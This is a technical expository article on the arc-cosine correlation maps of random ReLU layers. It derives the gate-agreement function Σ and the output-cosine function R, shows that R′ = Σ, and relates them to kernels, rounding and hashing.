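# The arc-cosine correlation map of ReLU networks: how the similarity of two inputs changes from layer to layer

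## Random ReLU layers and the two functions that describe them

The arc-cosine correlation map is a formula that predicts how similar a neural network layer's outputs will be for two inputs, given how similar the inputs are. Similarity means the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the map is named after the inverse cosine, arccos, which turns a cosine back into an angle. The formula applies to wide layers that have random weights and use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Networks usually begin training from random weights, so the map describes them at the start of training.

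Two functions share the name "arc-cosine". One, Σ, gives the share of units that are either on for both inputs or off for both. The other, R, gives the similarity of the units' outputs for the two inputs. Cho and Saul presented both as members of one family of kernels in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009). A kernel is a function that returns the inner product of two inputs after a fixed transformation.

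### What a layer computes

A layer of m units receives an input a made of n numbers. Each unit has its own list of n weights, w. It multiplies each input number by the matching weight and adds the products to get its pre-activation, w·a. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, but here all biases start at zero. ReLU then turns the pre-activation into the unit's output. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, write the whole layer as φ(Wz + b), where z is the input, W the table of all the weights, b the list of biases and φ the activation function.

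Every ReLU unit has a gate, which is 1 when the pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit's output is its pre-activation multiplied by its gate.

The running example uses two inputs, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.866), which are vectors of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart. A unit with weights (1, −1) has pre-activation 1 for a and −0.366 for b, so its gate is on for a and off for b, and its outputs are 1 and 0. A unit with weights (0.5, 1) has pre-activations 0.5 and 1.116, so both gates are on and the outputs equal the pre-activations. The outputs of one unit give little information about the angle between a and b, but those of a few thousand random units are enough to estimate it closely.

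### Gaussian weights and the factor 2

Before training, software commonly draws each weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The variance must also be chosen, and a bad choice can stop a deep network from learning. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) worked out the right variance for ReLU in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*.

Their argument follows the average squared size of the signal through one layer. Call this quantity q for the n numbers entering a unit. The pre-activation is a sum of n products of a weight and an input number, so its variance is n·Var(w)·q. Because the weights are symmetric around zero, the pre-activation is negative as often as it is positive. ReLU erases the negative half, and with it half of the mean square. The average squared output is therefore

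½ · n · Var(w) · q.

This equals q exactly when Var(w) = 2/n. Drawing Gaussian weights with that variance and setting the biases to zero is called He initialisation. With any other variance, every layer multiplies the mean square by the same factor other than 1, so the mean square grows or shrinks exponentially with depth.

The older "Xavier" initialisation uses variance 1/n, which is correct for layers without a nonlinearity. In a ReLU network it halves the signal's mean square at each layer, so after 30 layers the mean square has dropped by a factor of about a billion. Kaiming He and colleagues trained image classifiers with variances 1/n and 2/n. In a 14-layer model the choice hardly affected accuracy, with error rates of 33.82% and 33.90% on the ImageNet benchmark. At 22 layers both networks converged, but the one with the larger variance began to improve sooner. At 30 layers the network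 with the larger variance still learned, while the Xavier network stalled completely.

However, keeping the size of each signal steady does not keep different signals apart. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2018) point out in *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* that the 2015 analysis did not track the correlation between two inputs. Tracking it requires a second calculation, which follows the angle between the two signals.

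### Why a random layer acts as a fixed function

Consider a single unit and let the two inputs pass through it in turn. Its pre-activations are w·a and w·b. They are random because w is random, and they are related because both use the same w. With independent zero-mean weights, the average of the product (w·a)(w·b) is Var(w) times the inner product a·b. Dividing by the two standard deviations cancels Var(w) and leaves

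x = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) = cos θ,

where ‖a‖ is the length of a and θ is the angle between the inputs. So the statistical correlation of the two pre-activations is the same number as the cosine of a geometric angle. For the inputs 60 degrees apart, x = 0.5. A random bias would break this identity, since it adds the same amount to both pre-activations and makes them more alike than the inputs are.

A sum of Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so the pair (w·a, w·b) follows a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The two variances and the correlation determine this distribution completely, so the inputs affect it only through these three numbers. Two photographs at 60 degrees to each other produce pre-activations with the same statistics as two vectors of pure noise with the same lengths and angle.

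The other units in the layer have their own independent weights, so each is an independent draw from this same distribution. To compare the layer's two outputs, one multiplies each unit's output for a by its output for b and averages over the m units. Martens and colleagues derive the map from the fact that an average of independent draws approaches its expected value as the number of draws grows. For example, the expected share of matching gates for the 60-degree pair is 2/3, and the observed share typically differs from this by about 0.05 in a layer of 100 units and about 0.005 in a layer of 10,000. In the infinite-width limit, an idealisation in which every such average equals its expected value, the map is a fixed function with no randomness.

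The same reasoning applies to deeper layers. The second layer takes the first layer's two output vectors as inputs, and again only their lengths and the angle between them matter. A convolutional layer, however, slides small filters across an image. With the usual random filters, as Martens and colleagues note, the similarity at one output location depends on similarities at many input locations, so no map of a single number can describe the layer.

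To get a function of x alone, we still have to remove the dependence on the inputs' lengths. ReLU allows this because max(0, λz) = λ·max(0, z) for any λ ≥ 0. If the input a doubles in length, every pre-activation and output for a doubles, and no gate changes, so the angle between the two output vectors stays the same. Lengths and angles can therefore be tracked separately, with He initialisation controlling the lengths. Most activation functions lack this property. For the S-shaped error function, Martens and colleagues give a map that depends on the size of the incoming signal as well as the correlation, so tracking angles through such a network requires tracking lengths too.

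### Σ and R side by side

The order-zero map is

Σ(x) = 1/2 + arcsin(x)/π = (π − arccos x)/π.

Σ gives the share of gates on which the two inputs agree. In a layer of 900 units, two inputs 60 degrees apart both turn on about 300 units, both leave about 300 off, and disagree on the remaining 300, so Σ(0.5) = 600/900 ≈ 0.667. Σ is also the cosine between the two lists of gates, written as vectors of ones and zeros. It is therefore the correlation map of a layer of step units, which output 1 when their pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise.

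The order-one map is

R(x) = [√(1 − x²) + x(π − arccos x)]/π.

R gives the cosine between the two vectors of ReLU outputs. For the inputs 60 degrees apart, R(0.5) ≈ 0.609, which corresponds to an angle of about 52.5 degrees, so one random ReLU layer reduces the angle by about 7.5 degrees.

| Angle between inputs | x | Σ(x), share of matching gates | R(x), cosine of ReLU outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
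| 180° | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.333 | 0.109 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 | 0.318 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.609 |
| 30° | 0.866 | 0.833 | 0.881 |
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Σ falls in a straight line as the angle widens, while R follows a curve. Neither is ever negative. R cannot be negative because ReLU outputs are never negative, so two output vectors are at most 90 degrees apart. Perpendicular inputs produce outputs with similarity 1/π, or about 0.318. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) contrasts this with the S-shaped activation tanh, whose outputs are negative as often as positive and which keeps perpendicular inputs perpendicular.

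Similarity changes from layer to layer according to R, because the next layer receives the ReLU outputs, not the gates. Calling Σ "the map of a ReLU layer" confuses the two functions. Using Σ in place of R would give the 60-degree pair a correlation of 0.667 after one layer, an angle of about 48 degrees instead of the correct 52.5, and over many layers the two maps lead to different end points. Σ still matters in the theory of ReLU networks because it is the derivative of R, as proved later, and it appears wherever slopes or gradients do.

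Cho and Saul saw this difference in practice. They stacked their kernels to imitate networks of up to six layers and used them in support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier. The stacks performed well only with the order-one kernel in every layer above the first. They had no formal explanation, but guessed that this was because the order-one kernel preserves the lengths of its inputs, whereas the order-zero kernel gives every input length 1 and so discards that information. Their results concern accuracy on two image-classification tasks, and the case for iterating R in a ReLU network does not depend on them.

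R is the cosine between the raw output vectors, which differs from their Pearson correlation because ReLU outputs have a positive mean and the Pearson correlation subtracts it. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) works out the mean-subtracted quantities for pre-activations of variance 1. At x = 0.5, the covariance of the outputs is 0.1453 and the variance of each is 0.341, which gives a Pearson correlation of about 0.43. The layer therefore raises the cosine from 0.5 to 0.609 but lowers the Pearson correlation from 0.5 to about 0.43. The cosine is the measure that matters for the next layer, because that layer's weights multiply the raw outputs, mean included. By the calculation that gave x = cos θ, the correlation of the next layer's pre-activations equals the cosine between those raw output vectors.

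### Names and symbols in the literature

Several research communities arrived at these functions in different ways and use different names for them. Cho and Saul write k₀ and k₁ for kernels of two input vectors. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, write κ₀ and κ₁ for functions of the cosine alone, which are Σ and R. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026), on diffusion models, uses the same pair. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2017), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, define the "dual activation" of any activation function as the expected product of its values at two Gaussian variables with variance 1 and correlation ρ. Martens and colleagues use the term C map, and Hayou and colleagues use a correlation function f.

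Factors of 2 cause most of the apparent disagreements. For pre-activations of variance 1, the expected product of two ReLU outputs is R(x)/2, because each output has a mean square of 1/2. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) derives the chance that both gates are on as (π − θ)/(2π), which is half of Σ because it leaves out the units that are off for both inputs. Niu, Anitescu and Chen keep the halves in *Neighborhood Sampling Does Not Learn the Same Graph Neural Network* (2025). Daniely and colleagues remove them by multiplying the activation function by √2, which has the same effect as the 2 in He initialisation.

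| Source | Term | Counterpart of Σ | Counterpart of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Saul | arc-cosine kernels of order 0 and 1 | k₀ | k₁ divided by both input lengths |
| Bietti and Mairal | arc-cosine kernels as functions of the cosine | κ₀ | κ₁ |
| Daniely and colleagues | dual activation | dual of √2 × step | dual of √2 × ReLU |
| Martens and colleagues | C map | slope of the ReLU C map | ReLU C map |
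| Hayou and colleagues | correlation function | slope of f | f, for ReLU with He initialisation |
| Niu and colleagues | expected products Ċ and C | 2Ċ | 2C divided by both standard deviations |

Some papers use arcsin where others use arccos. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), for example, the function for the derivative of ReLU is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The two forms agree because arcsin x + arccos x = π/2.

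Σ is the easiest symbol to misread, because many papers use it for a covariance matrix or for the covariance between two inputs at a given layer. In Bietti and Mairal's recursion, Σ with a layer number k is the covariance after k layers, and κ₁ produces it from the previous layer's covariance, so their Σ is related to R. *An Empirical Analysis of the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) puts a dot over Σ for the quantity built from κ₀. In papers on neural tangent kernels, a dotted Σ usually corresponds to the Σ defined here and an undotted one to a covariance.

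## Deriving Σ from Gaussian weights

The formula Σ(x) = (π − arccos x)/π holds because a unit's Gaussian weight vector is equally likely to point in any direction. For a given input, the unit's gate depends only on that direction, so the probability that the gate is in the same state for two inputs depends only on the angle between them.

### The wedge argument

If the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, the probability density of the weight vector w depends only on its length ‖w‖. Applying a fixed rotation to w therefore leaves its distribution unchanged.

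The gate for input a is on when w·a > 0, that is, when w makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with a. For two inputs a and b, we can ignore the part of w perpendicular to both, since it adds nothing to w·a or w·b. The remaining part is a two-dimensional Gaussian vector in the plane through a and b, and its direction ψ is uniform over the full circle. Its length affects the size of the pre-activations but not their signs.

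Measure ψ from a, and place b at angle θ. The unit is on for a when ψ lies between −90° and 90°, and on for b when ψ lies between θ − 90° and θ + 90°. These two half-circles overlap from θ − 90° to 90°, a wedge of angle 180° − θ, or π − θ in radians. The full circle is 2π, so

P(both on) = (π − θ)/(2π).

For the inputs 60 degrees apart, the wedge runs from −30° to 90°, a third of the circle. In the earlier example, the unit with weights (0.5, 1) points at about 63°, inside the wedge. The unit with weights (1, −1) points at −45°, outside the wedge, so it was on only for input a.

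The opposite wedge has the same size and contains the units that are off for both inputs. In the other two wedges, each of angle θ, exactly one of the two gates is on, so the gates differ with probability 2θ/(2π) = θ/π.

A single gate is on with probability 1/2. Dividing P(both on) by 1/2 gives

Σ = (π − θ)/π.

Cho and Saul include this division in their definition. Their order-zero kernel is twice the average product of the two gates over Gaussian weights, so the kernel of an input with itself equals 1. The angular part of their formula, J₀(θ) = π − θ, is the angle of the wedge.

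Goemans and Williamson's *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming* (1995) works on the whole sphere of directions instead of projecting onto a plane. The directions that have a positive dot product with the first vector and a negative one with the second form a slice of the sphere's surface, shaped like the peel on one segment of an orange. The slice has angle θ, so it covers θ/(2π) of the surface in any number of dimensions.

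### Sheppard's formula

The same result can be derived from the correlation alone, without drawing the inputs. Scale the two pre-activations to variance 1 and call them U and V. They are Gaussian with correlation x, and Sheppard's formula gives the chance that both are positive:

P(U > 0, V > 0) = 1/4 + arcsin(x)/(2π).

The result is named after the statistician W. F. Sheppard, but Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010) point out in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* that Stieltjes had proposed it earlier.

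To prove it, write U = Z₁ and V = xZ₁ + √(1 − x²)·Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard Gaussians. Then V has variance x² + (1 − x²) = 1 and correlation x with U, as required. In the (Z₁, Z₂) plane, U is positive in the right half, and V is positive above the line Z₂ = −xZ₁/√(1 − x²), which slopes downward at an angle of arcsin x when x is positive. Both are positive in the wedge from −arcsin x to π/2. Because the direction of the point (Z₁, Z₂) is uniform, dividing the wedge's angle, π/2 + arcsin x, by 2π gives the formula. *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation* (2011) describes this change of coordinates as "whitening", which removes the correlation and turns the quadrant where both variables are positive into a wedge.

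The arcsin and arccos forms of Σ describe the same wedge, whose angle is 90° + arcsin x, or equivalently 180° − arccos x. At x = 0.5, these are 90° + 30° and 180° − 60°, which both equal 120°. *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) gives both forms.

A third proof uses calculus. By Plackett's identity, the probability that U and V are both positive grows with their correlation x at a rate equal to their joint density at (0, 0), which is 1/(2π√(1 − x²)). At x = 0 the variables are independent, so the probability is 1/4. Integrating the rate from 0 to x adds arcsin(x)/(2π). Σ is twice this probability, so its slope is twice the density.

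### What Σ counts

In a layer of 1,000 units, the expected counts for two inputs 60 degrees apart are as follows.

| | On for b | Off for b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On for a | 333 | 167 | 500 |
| Off for a | 167 | 333 | 500 |

This table gives Σ(0.5) ≈ 0.667 in three ways. First, the gates agree on 333 + 333 of the 1,000 units. Second, 333 of the 500 units that are on for a are also on for b, so Σ is also the chance that a unit on for one input is on for the other. Third, the cosine between the two lists of ones and zeros is 333/500, because their inner product is the number of units on for both and each list has squared length 500.

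The three numbers are equal because each input turns on half of the units, which is only approximately true in a real layer. Suppose a draw of the weights has 340 units on for both inputs, 325 off for both, 160 on for a only and 175 on for b only. The share of matching gates is then 0.665, the chance of being on for b given a is 0.680, and the cosine is about 0.670. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) bounds such deviations. For 1,000 units, the bound puts the share of units on for both inputs within about 0.043 of its expected value with a probability of at least 95%. The bound is loose, since the standard deviation in the 60-degree case is only about 0.015.

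The Pearson correlation of the gates is a different quantity. Each gate has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4. The covariance of the two gates is P(both on) − 1/4 = arcsin(x)/(2π), and dividing by the variance gives

(2/π) arcsin x = 2Σ(x) − 1.

This is 1/3 for the 60-degree pair and 0 for perpendicular inputs. It also equals the average product of the signs of U and V, where the product is +1 when the signs match and −1 when they differ. For perpendicular inputs, Σ is 1/2 because two independent gates still match half the time.

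It also appears in statistics, in Kendall's tau, a measure of correlation that uses only ranks. To compute tau, we compare data points two at a time and record whether the point with the higher first value also has the higher second value. Xu and colleagues list its expected value as (2/π) arcsin ρ for Gaussian data with correlation ρ. This is because each comparison checks whether the difference in first values has the same sign as the difference in second values, and these two differences are Gaussian with mean zero and correlation ρ.

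Σ describes pairs of inputs, but it also determines the probability that a unit is on for all three of any three inputs. Xu and colleagues derive this probability from the pairwise formula as 1/8 + (1/(4π)) times the sum of the three pairwise arcsines. For three inputs that are all 60 degrees apart, it is 1/4. There is no comparable shortcut for four inputs, and the general formula contains an integral that one has to evaluate numerically.

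### The shape of Σ and its steep ends

Σ rises from 0 at x = −1 through 1/2 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. It is symmetric about its midpoint: Σ(−x) = 1 − Σ(x), because replacing b by −b flips every gate for b. Its slope is

Σ′(x) = 1/(π√(1 − x²)).

The slope is lowest at x = 0, where it is 1/π ≈ 0.318. It rises to about 0.368 at x = 0.5 and 2.26 at x = 0.99, and becomes infinite at x = ±1.

As a function of the angle, however, Σ is a straight line. Plotted against the correlation x = cos θ, it is steep at the ends because cos θ changes little with θ there. Near θ = 0, we have 1 − x ≈ θ²/2, so the share of gates that differ, θ/π, is about √(2(1 − x))/π.

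| Angle θ | 1 − x | Share of gates that differ | Ratio of share to 1 − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.0152 | 0.0556 | 3.7 |
| 1° | 0.000152 | 0.00556 | 36 |
| 0.1° | 0.00000152 | 0.000556 | 365 |

Two inputs one degree apart have a correlation of 0.99985, and yet they disagree on about 56 gates in a layer of 10,000 units.

Each gate is either 0 or 1. When an input turns through a small angle θ, a share of the gates proportional to θ flips. The squared distance between the gate vectors before and after the turn is the number of flipped gates, so it is also proportional to θ. With a smooth activation function, every output would instead shift by an amount proportional to θ, and the squared distance would be proportional to θ².

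Cho and Saul (2011), in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, conclude that the gate vectors do not form an ordinary curved surface, on which short paths have well-defined lengths. Scaled to length 1, two gate vectors are a squared distance of 2θ/π apart, so the distance for the 60-degree pair is about 0.82. If one goes from a to b in 100 equal turns, each step has length 0.082 and the total is about 8.2. With 10,000 turns the total is about 82, and it grows without limit as the steps shrink. The order-one kernel, which belongs to the ReLU outputs, does produce such a surface.

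### Random hyperplanes in rounding and hashing

For each unit, the inputs with w·a = 0 form a hyperplane through the origin, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The unit is on for inputs on one side and off for inputs on the other, so two inputs have different gates exactly when the hyperplane separates them. The share of hyperplanes that separate two inputs is θ/π, where θ is the angle between the inputs. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) counts differing gates in this way, but describes the share as proportional to the straight-line distance between two inputs of length 1. This is approximately right, since the ratio of the share to the distance rises only from 0.318 for nearby inputs to 0.5 for opposite ones.

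Computer scientists were using random hyperplanes well before this work on ReLU networks. Goemans and Williamson applied them to the maximum cut problem, which involves dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. Finding the best division is computationally hard. Their method solves an easier problem, in which each node receives a vector of length 1 and each link contributes its weight times (1 − x)/2, where x is the cosine of the angle θ between the vectors at its two ends. A random hyperplane then divides the nodes into two groups, separating the ends of a given link with probability θ/π.

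The quality of the method depends on the ratio of θ/π to (1 − cos θ)/2, which is smallest at about 134 degrees, where it is 0.87856. The expected weight of the cut is therefore at least 0.878 times the maximum, whereas the best earlier guarantee was one half. For a ReLU layer, the same inequality means that two inputs with correlation x are expected to disagree on at least a fraction 0.878·(1 − x)/2 of the gates. The table shows that at small angles they disagree on far more than this bound.

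Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, used the same procedure to store vectors compactly. Each random hyperplane gives one bit, depending on which side of it the vector lies, and two vectors receive the same bit with probability 1 − θ/π, which is Σ. One can then estimate the angle between two vectors by counting the bits on which they differ, without the original vectors. The gates of a random ReLU layer without biases are bits of this kind. If two inputs differ on 340 of 1,000 gates, the estimated angle is 0.34 × 180 ≈ 61 degrees, with a typical error of almost 3 degrees.

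### Other weight distributions and nonzero biases

The wedge argument uses the Gaussian distribution only to make all directions equally likely. Any distribution with this rotational symmetry gives the same Σ, because the length of w doesn't affect the gates. Tsuchida, Roosta-Khorasani and Gallagher (2018), in *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs*, proved the corresponding result for ReLU outputs, where the weights also need a finite variance. One of their examples is the multivariate t-distribution, which produces extreme weights more often than the Gaussian.

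Rotational symmetry is rare among distributions that draw each weight independently. Uniform weights, which software also offers for initialisation, do not have it. If both weights of a unit are uniform between −1 and 1, the vector w is spread evenly over a square, and the corners make diagonal directions more likely. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866), the gates then match with probability 0.644, instead of the 0.667 that rotational symmetry gives. If each weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the gates match with probability 0.5.

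These errors disappear when the inputs have many coordinates of similar size. Each pre-activation is then a sum of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual weights. Tsuchida and colleagues prove convergence for independent weights with mean zero and a finite third moment, provided that the largest coordinate divided by the input's length shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) as the number of coordinates n grows. This condition holds for an input whose coordinates are all equal, where the ratio is n^(−1/2), but fails for an input with only one nonzero coordinate, where the ratio is always 1. The theorem covers activation functions that are continuous almost everywhere, including the step function.

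Tsuchida and colleagues checked the condition on photographs of faces and recordings of speech, resampled to different sizes, and found it reasonable for both. They also simulated layers with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, using t-distributed weights and a family of independent weights that includes distributions close to uniform. The measured angles followed the Gaussian prediction in each case. These simulations compared ReLU outputs, not gates, but the predictions for both rest on the same Gaussian approximation for the pre-activations. They also conclude that, since wide layers with independent, zero-mean weights all behave nearly alike, a network that has learned something useful should have weights that depart from this pattern.

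The other requirement is a bias of zero. A fixed nonzero threshold moves every unit's hyperplane away from the origin, so the direction of w alone no longer determines the gate. Cho and Saul found that the formula for step units with such a threshold contains integrals with no closed form. Random Gaussian biases are easier to handle. Chaudhari and Moura treat the bias as one more weight, attached to an extra input coordinate that is the same for every input. The wedge argument then applies unchanged to the extended inputs, but the angle between them is smaller. With a bias of the same variance as each weight, the 60-degree pair becomes (1, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0.866, 1), which are 41.4 degrees apart, and the share of matching gates rises from 0.667 to 0.770. The share now also depends on the lengths of the original inputs. If both are ten times longer, the extra coordinate hardly changes the angle,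 and the share is 0.668.

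## From on/off agreement to the correlation of ReLU outputs

Comparing two ReLU outputs takes the sizes of the pre-activations as well as their signs. As before, let U and V be the two pre-activations scaled to variance 1, with correlation x. With φ(z) = max(0, z), each output has a mean square of 1/2, so

R(x) = 2·E[φ(U)φ(V)],

where E is the average over the Gaussian weights. The easiest way to find R is to ask how fast it changes with x, because that rate is Σ(x).

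### Why the derivative of R is Σ

Price's theorem states that for Gaussian variables with mean zero, variance 1 and correlation x,

d/dx E[φ(U)φ(V)] = E[φ′(U)φ′(V)].

To prove it, write U = Z₁ and V = xZ₁ + sZ₂ as in the proof of Sheppard's formula, with s = √(1 − x²). When x increases, V changes at the rate Z₁ − (x/s)Z₂, so the derivative is

E[Z₁φ(Z₁)φ′(V)] − (x/s)·E[Z₂φ(Z₁)φ′(V)].

Gaussian integration by parts, E[Z·g(Z)] = E[g′(Z)], removes the factors Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ appears in both φ(Z₁) and V, so the first average becomes E[φ′(U)φ′(V)] + x·E[φ(U)φ″(V)]. Z₂ appears only in V, with coefficient s, so the second average becomes s·E[φ(U)φ″(V)]. Subtracting x/s times the second average from the first cancels the φ″ terms and leaves E[φ′(U)φ′(V)].

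The derivative of ReLU is the step function, which is the unit's gate. E[φ′(U)φ′(V)] is therefore the chance that both gates are on, or Σ(x)/2. Doubling both sides gives

R′(x) = Σ(x).

The same factor of 2 normalises both maps because a ReLU output and a gate both have a mean square of 1/2. For most other activation functions the two factors differ, so the slope of the map is only proportional to the map of the derivative. As a numerical check, raising x from 0.50 to 0.51 raises R from 0.6090 to 0.6157, a slope of 0.67, which is close to Σ(0.5) = 0.667.

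The proof uses φ″, which is not an ordinary function for ReLU: φ′ jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so φ″ is an infinitely narrow spike there. Some versions of the theorem exclude this case. *A quantitative replica-symmetric bound for Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model* (2026), on a model of disordered magnets, states the theorem for bounded functions with two continuous derivatives, and ReLU is neither bounded nor smooth. *A general version of Price's theorem* (Voigtlaender, 2017) proves a version that covers ReLU. It applies whenever the product φ(u)φ(v) and its derivative, taken once in u and once in v, are functions that grow no faster than some power of u and v. For ReLU, that derivative is the product of two gates, which never exceeds 1.

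According to Voigtlaender, Price published the theorem in 1958 for products of one-variable functions, and McMahon extended it in 1964 to general functions of two variables, but neither made clear which functions the theorem covers. The rigorous proof uses the Fourier transform of the Gaussian density, where the correlation x appears only in the factor exp(−xξ₁ξ₂). Differentiating the density with respect to x multiplies its transform by −ξ₁ξ₂, and so does differentiating the density once in each variable.

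### The formula for R

At x = −1 we have V = −U, so at most one of the two gates is on and the product of the outputs is always zero. Hence R(−1) = 0, and R(x) is the area under Σ from −1 to x. Integrating by parts with Σ′(t) = 1/(π√(1 − t²)) gives

R(x) = xΣ(x) − ∫₋₁ˣ t/(π√(1 − t²)) dt = xΣ(x) + √(1 − x²)/π.

Hayou and colleagues start from the second derivative, R″(x) = 1/(π√(1 − x²)). They integrate it twice and fix the two constants with R′(0) = 1/2 and R(1) = 1.

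A direct integral over the weights confirms the result. Take inputs of length 1 and weights of variance 1, and return to the wedge argument, this time keeping the length r of the weight vector's projection as well as its direction ψ. The pre-activations are r cos ψ and r cos(ψ − θ), and both are positive in the wedge from θ − π/2 to π/2. The average of r² is 2 whatever the direction, so

R = (2/π) ∫ cos ψ cos(ψ − θ) dψ = (1/π) ∫ [cos θ + cos(2ψ − θ)] dψ,

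with both integrals over the wedge. The wedge has angle π − θ, so the first term in the bracket contributes (π − θ) cos θ. The second contributes sin θ. The sum, divided by π, is the formula for R with x = cos θ.

Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, use a third method, which shows where each term of R comes from. They write φ(U) as U times its gate and use Gaussian integration by parts to remove the factor U, which produces two derivatives. Differentiating φ(V) gives x times the probability that both gates are on, which becomes xΣ(x) after doubling. Differentiating the gate of U, which jumps at ReLU's corner, gives a spike at U = 0, where V equals √(1 − x²)·Z₂. After the same doubling, the spike contributes the second term, √(1 − x²)/π.

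For the 60-degree pair, about 300 units in a layer of 900 are on for both inputs. The product UV averages 0.5 over the whole layer but about 0.91 over these 300 units, because they exclude the units where U and V have opposite signs. The inner product of the two output vectors is then about 274. Each vector has a squared length of about 450, so the correlation is 274/450 ≈ 0.609. Multiplying the overall average of 0.5 by Σ gives only 0.333, and the second term, √(1 − x²)/π, adds the remaining 0.276.

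### The arc-cosine family

Σ and R are the first two members of an infinite family. In their 2009 paper, Cho and Saul consider units that output zⁿ when the pre-activation z is positive and 0 otherwise. The arc-cosine kernel of order n is twice the average product of two such outputs, for weights of variance 1:

kₙ(a, b) = (1/π)·‖a‖ⁿ‖b‖ⁿ·Jₙ(θ).

All the dependence on the angle is in

Jₙ(θ) = (−1)ⁿ (sin θ)^(2n+1) · [(1/sin θ)·d/dθ]ⁿ ((π − θ)/sin θ).

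The operator in square brackets differentiates with respect to θ and then divides by sin θ, and it is applied n times. For n = 1, differentiating (π − θ)/sin θ gives −1/sin θ − (π − θ) cos θ/sin²θ. Dividing by sin θ and multiplying by −sin³θ then gives sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ, which is πR.

| n | Output for z > 0 | Jₙ(θ) | Jₙ(0) | Jₙ(60°)/Jₙ(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | π − θ | π | 0.667 |
| 1 | z | sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ | π | 0.609 |
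| 2 | z² | 3 sin θ cos θ + (π − θ)(1 + 2 cos²θ) | 3π | 0.471 |

Dividing Jₙ by its value at θ = 0 gives the correlation map of the layer, so Σ = J₀/π and R = J₁/π. A layer of squared ReLUs lowers the correlation of the 60-degree pair from 0.5 to 0.471, whereas an ordinary ReLU layer raises it.

To derive the general formula, Cho and Saul reduce the average over weights to a single integral, ∫ cosⁿψ/(1 − cos θ cos ψ)ⁿ⁺¹ dψ from 0 to π/2. For n = 0, contour integration gives (π − θ)/sin θ. Differentiating this n times with respect to cos θ gives n! times the integral for order n, which is why the formula contains a repeated derivative. Price's theorem gives a simpler link between neighbouring orders. Since the derivative of zⁿ is n·zⁿ⁻¹, the derivative of Jₙ with respect to cos θ is n²Jₙ₋₁, and the relation R′ = Σ is the case n = 1.

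Cho and Saul credit part of this to Christopher Williams. His *Computation with Infinite Neural Networks* (1998), which followed a conference version, *Computing with Infinite Networks* (1996), derived exact covariance functions for networks with infinitely many sigmoidal (S-shaped) or Gaussian hidden units. Williams wanted to do Bayesian prediction, which the formulas can make easier with an infinite network than with a finite one. A sigmoid approaches a step as it gets steeper, which connects this work to Σ. Cho and Saul write that the order-zero kernel also follows from Williams's result and that related integrals for n = 0 appear in the 1998 paper. They knew of no earlier work on the general family.

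The contour method needs both outputs to have the same power. Jakub and Nica extended the family to averages of φ(U)ᵃφ(V)ᵇ with different powers a and b, which they needed to calculate random fluctuations in layers of finite width. For a ≥ 2 and b ≥ 1, integration by parts gives the recurrence

Jₐ,ᵦ = (a − 1)·Jₐ₋₂,ᵦ + b cos θ·Jₐ₋₁,ᵦ₋₁,

where the subscript β stands for the power b. Their functions leave out Cho and Saul's factor of 2π, so their J₁,₁ is R/2.

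### Power series from Hermite polynomials

Daniely and colleagues derive both maps differently, by expanding the activation function in Hermite polynomials. The first three are h₀ = 1, h₁ = z and h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2. Each later polynomial comes from taking the next power of z, subtracting its projections onto all the earlier polynomials, and scaling the result to mean square 1. For a standard Gaussian Z, the average of hₘ(Z)hₙ(Z) is then 1 if m = n and 0 otherwise.

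Any activation function with a finite mean square is a sum a₀h₀ + a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + …, with coefficients aₙ = E[φ(Z)hₙ(Z)]. For two Gaussians with correlation x, the average of hₘ(U)hₙ(V) is xⁿ if m = n and 0 otherwise. All the cross terms therefore vanish, and

E[φ(U)φ(V)] = a₀² + a₁²x + a₂²x² + …

The squared Hermite coefficients of the activation function are the power-series coefficients of its dual activation. For the step function multiplied by √2, the first coefficients are a₀ = 1/√2, a₁ = 1/√π and a₂ = 0. Squaring these and the later ones gives

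Σ(x) = 1/2 + x/π + x³/(6π) + 3x⁵/(40π) + …

For ReLU multiplied by √2, the series is

R(x) = 1/π + x/2 + x²/(2π) + x⁴/(24π) + x⁶/(80π) + …

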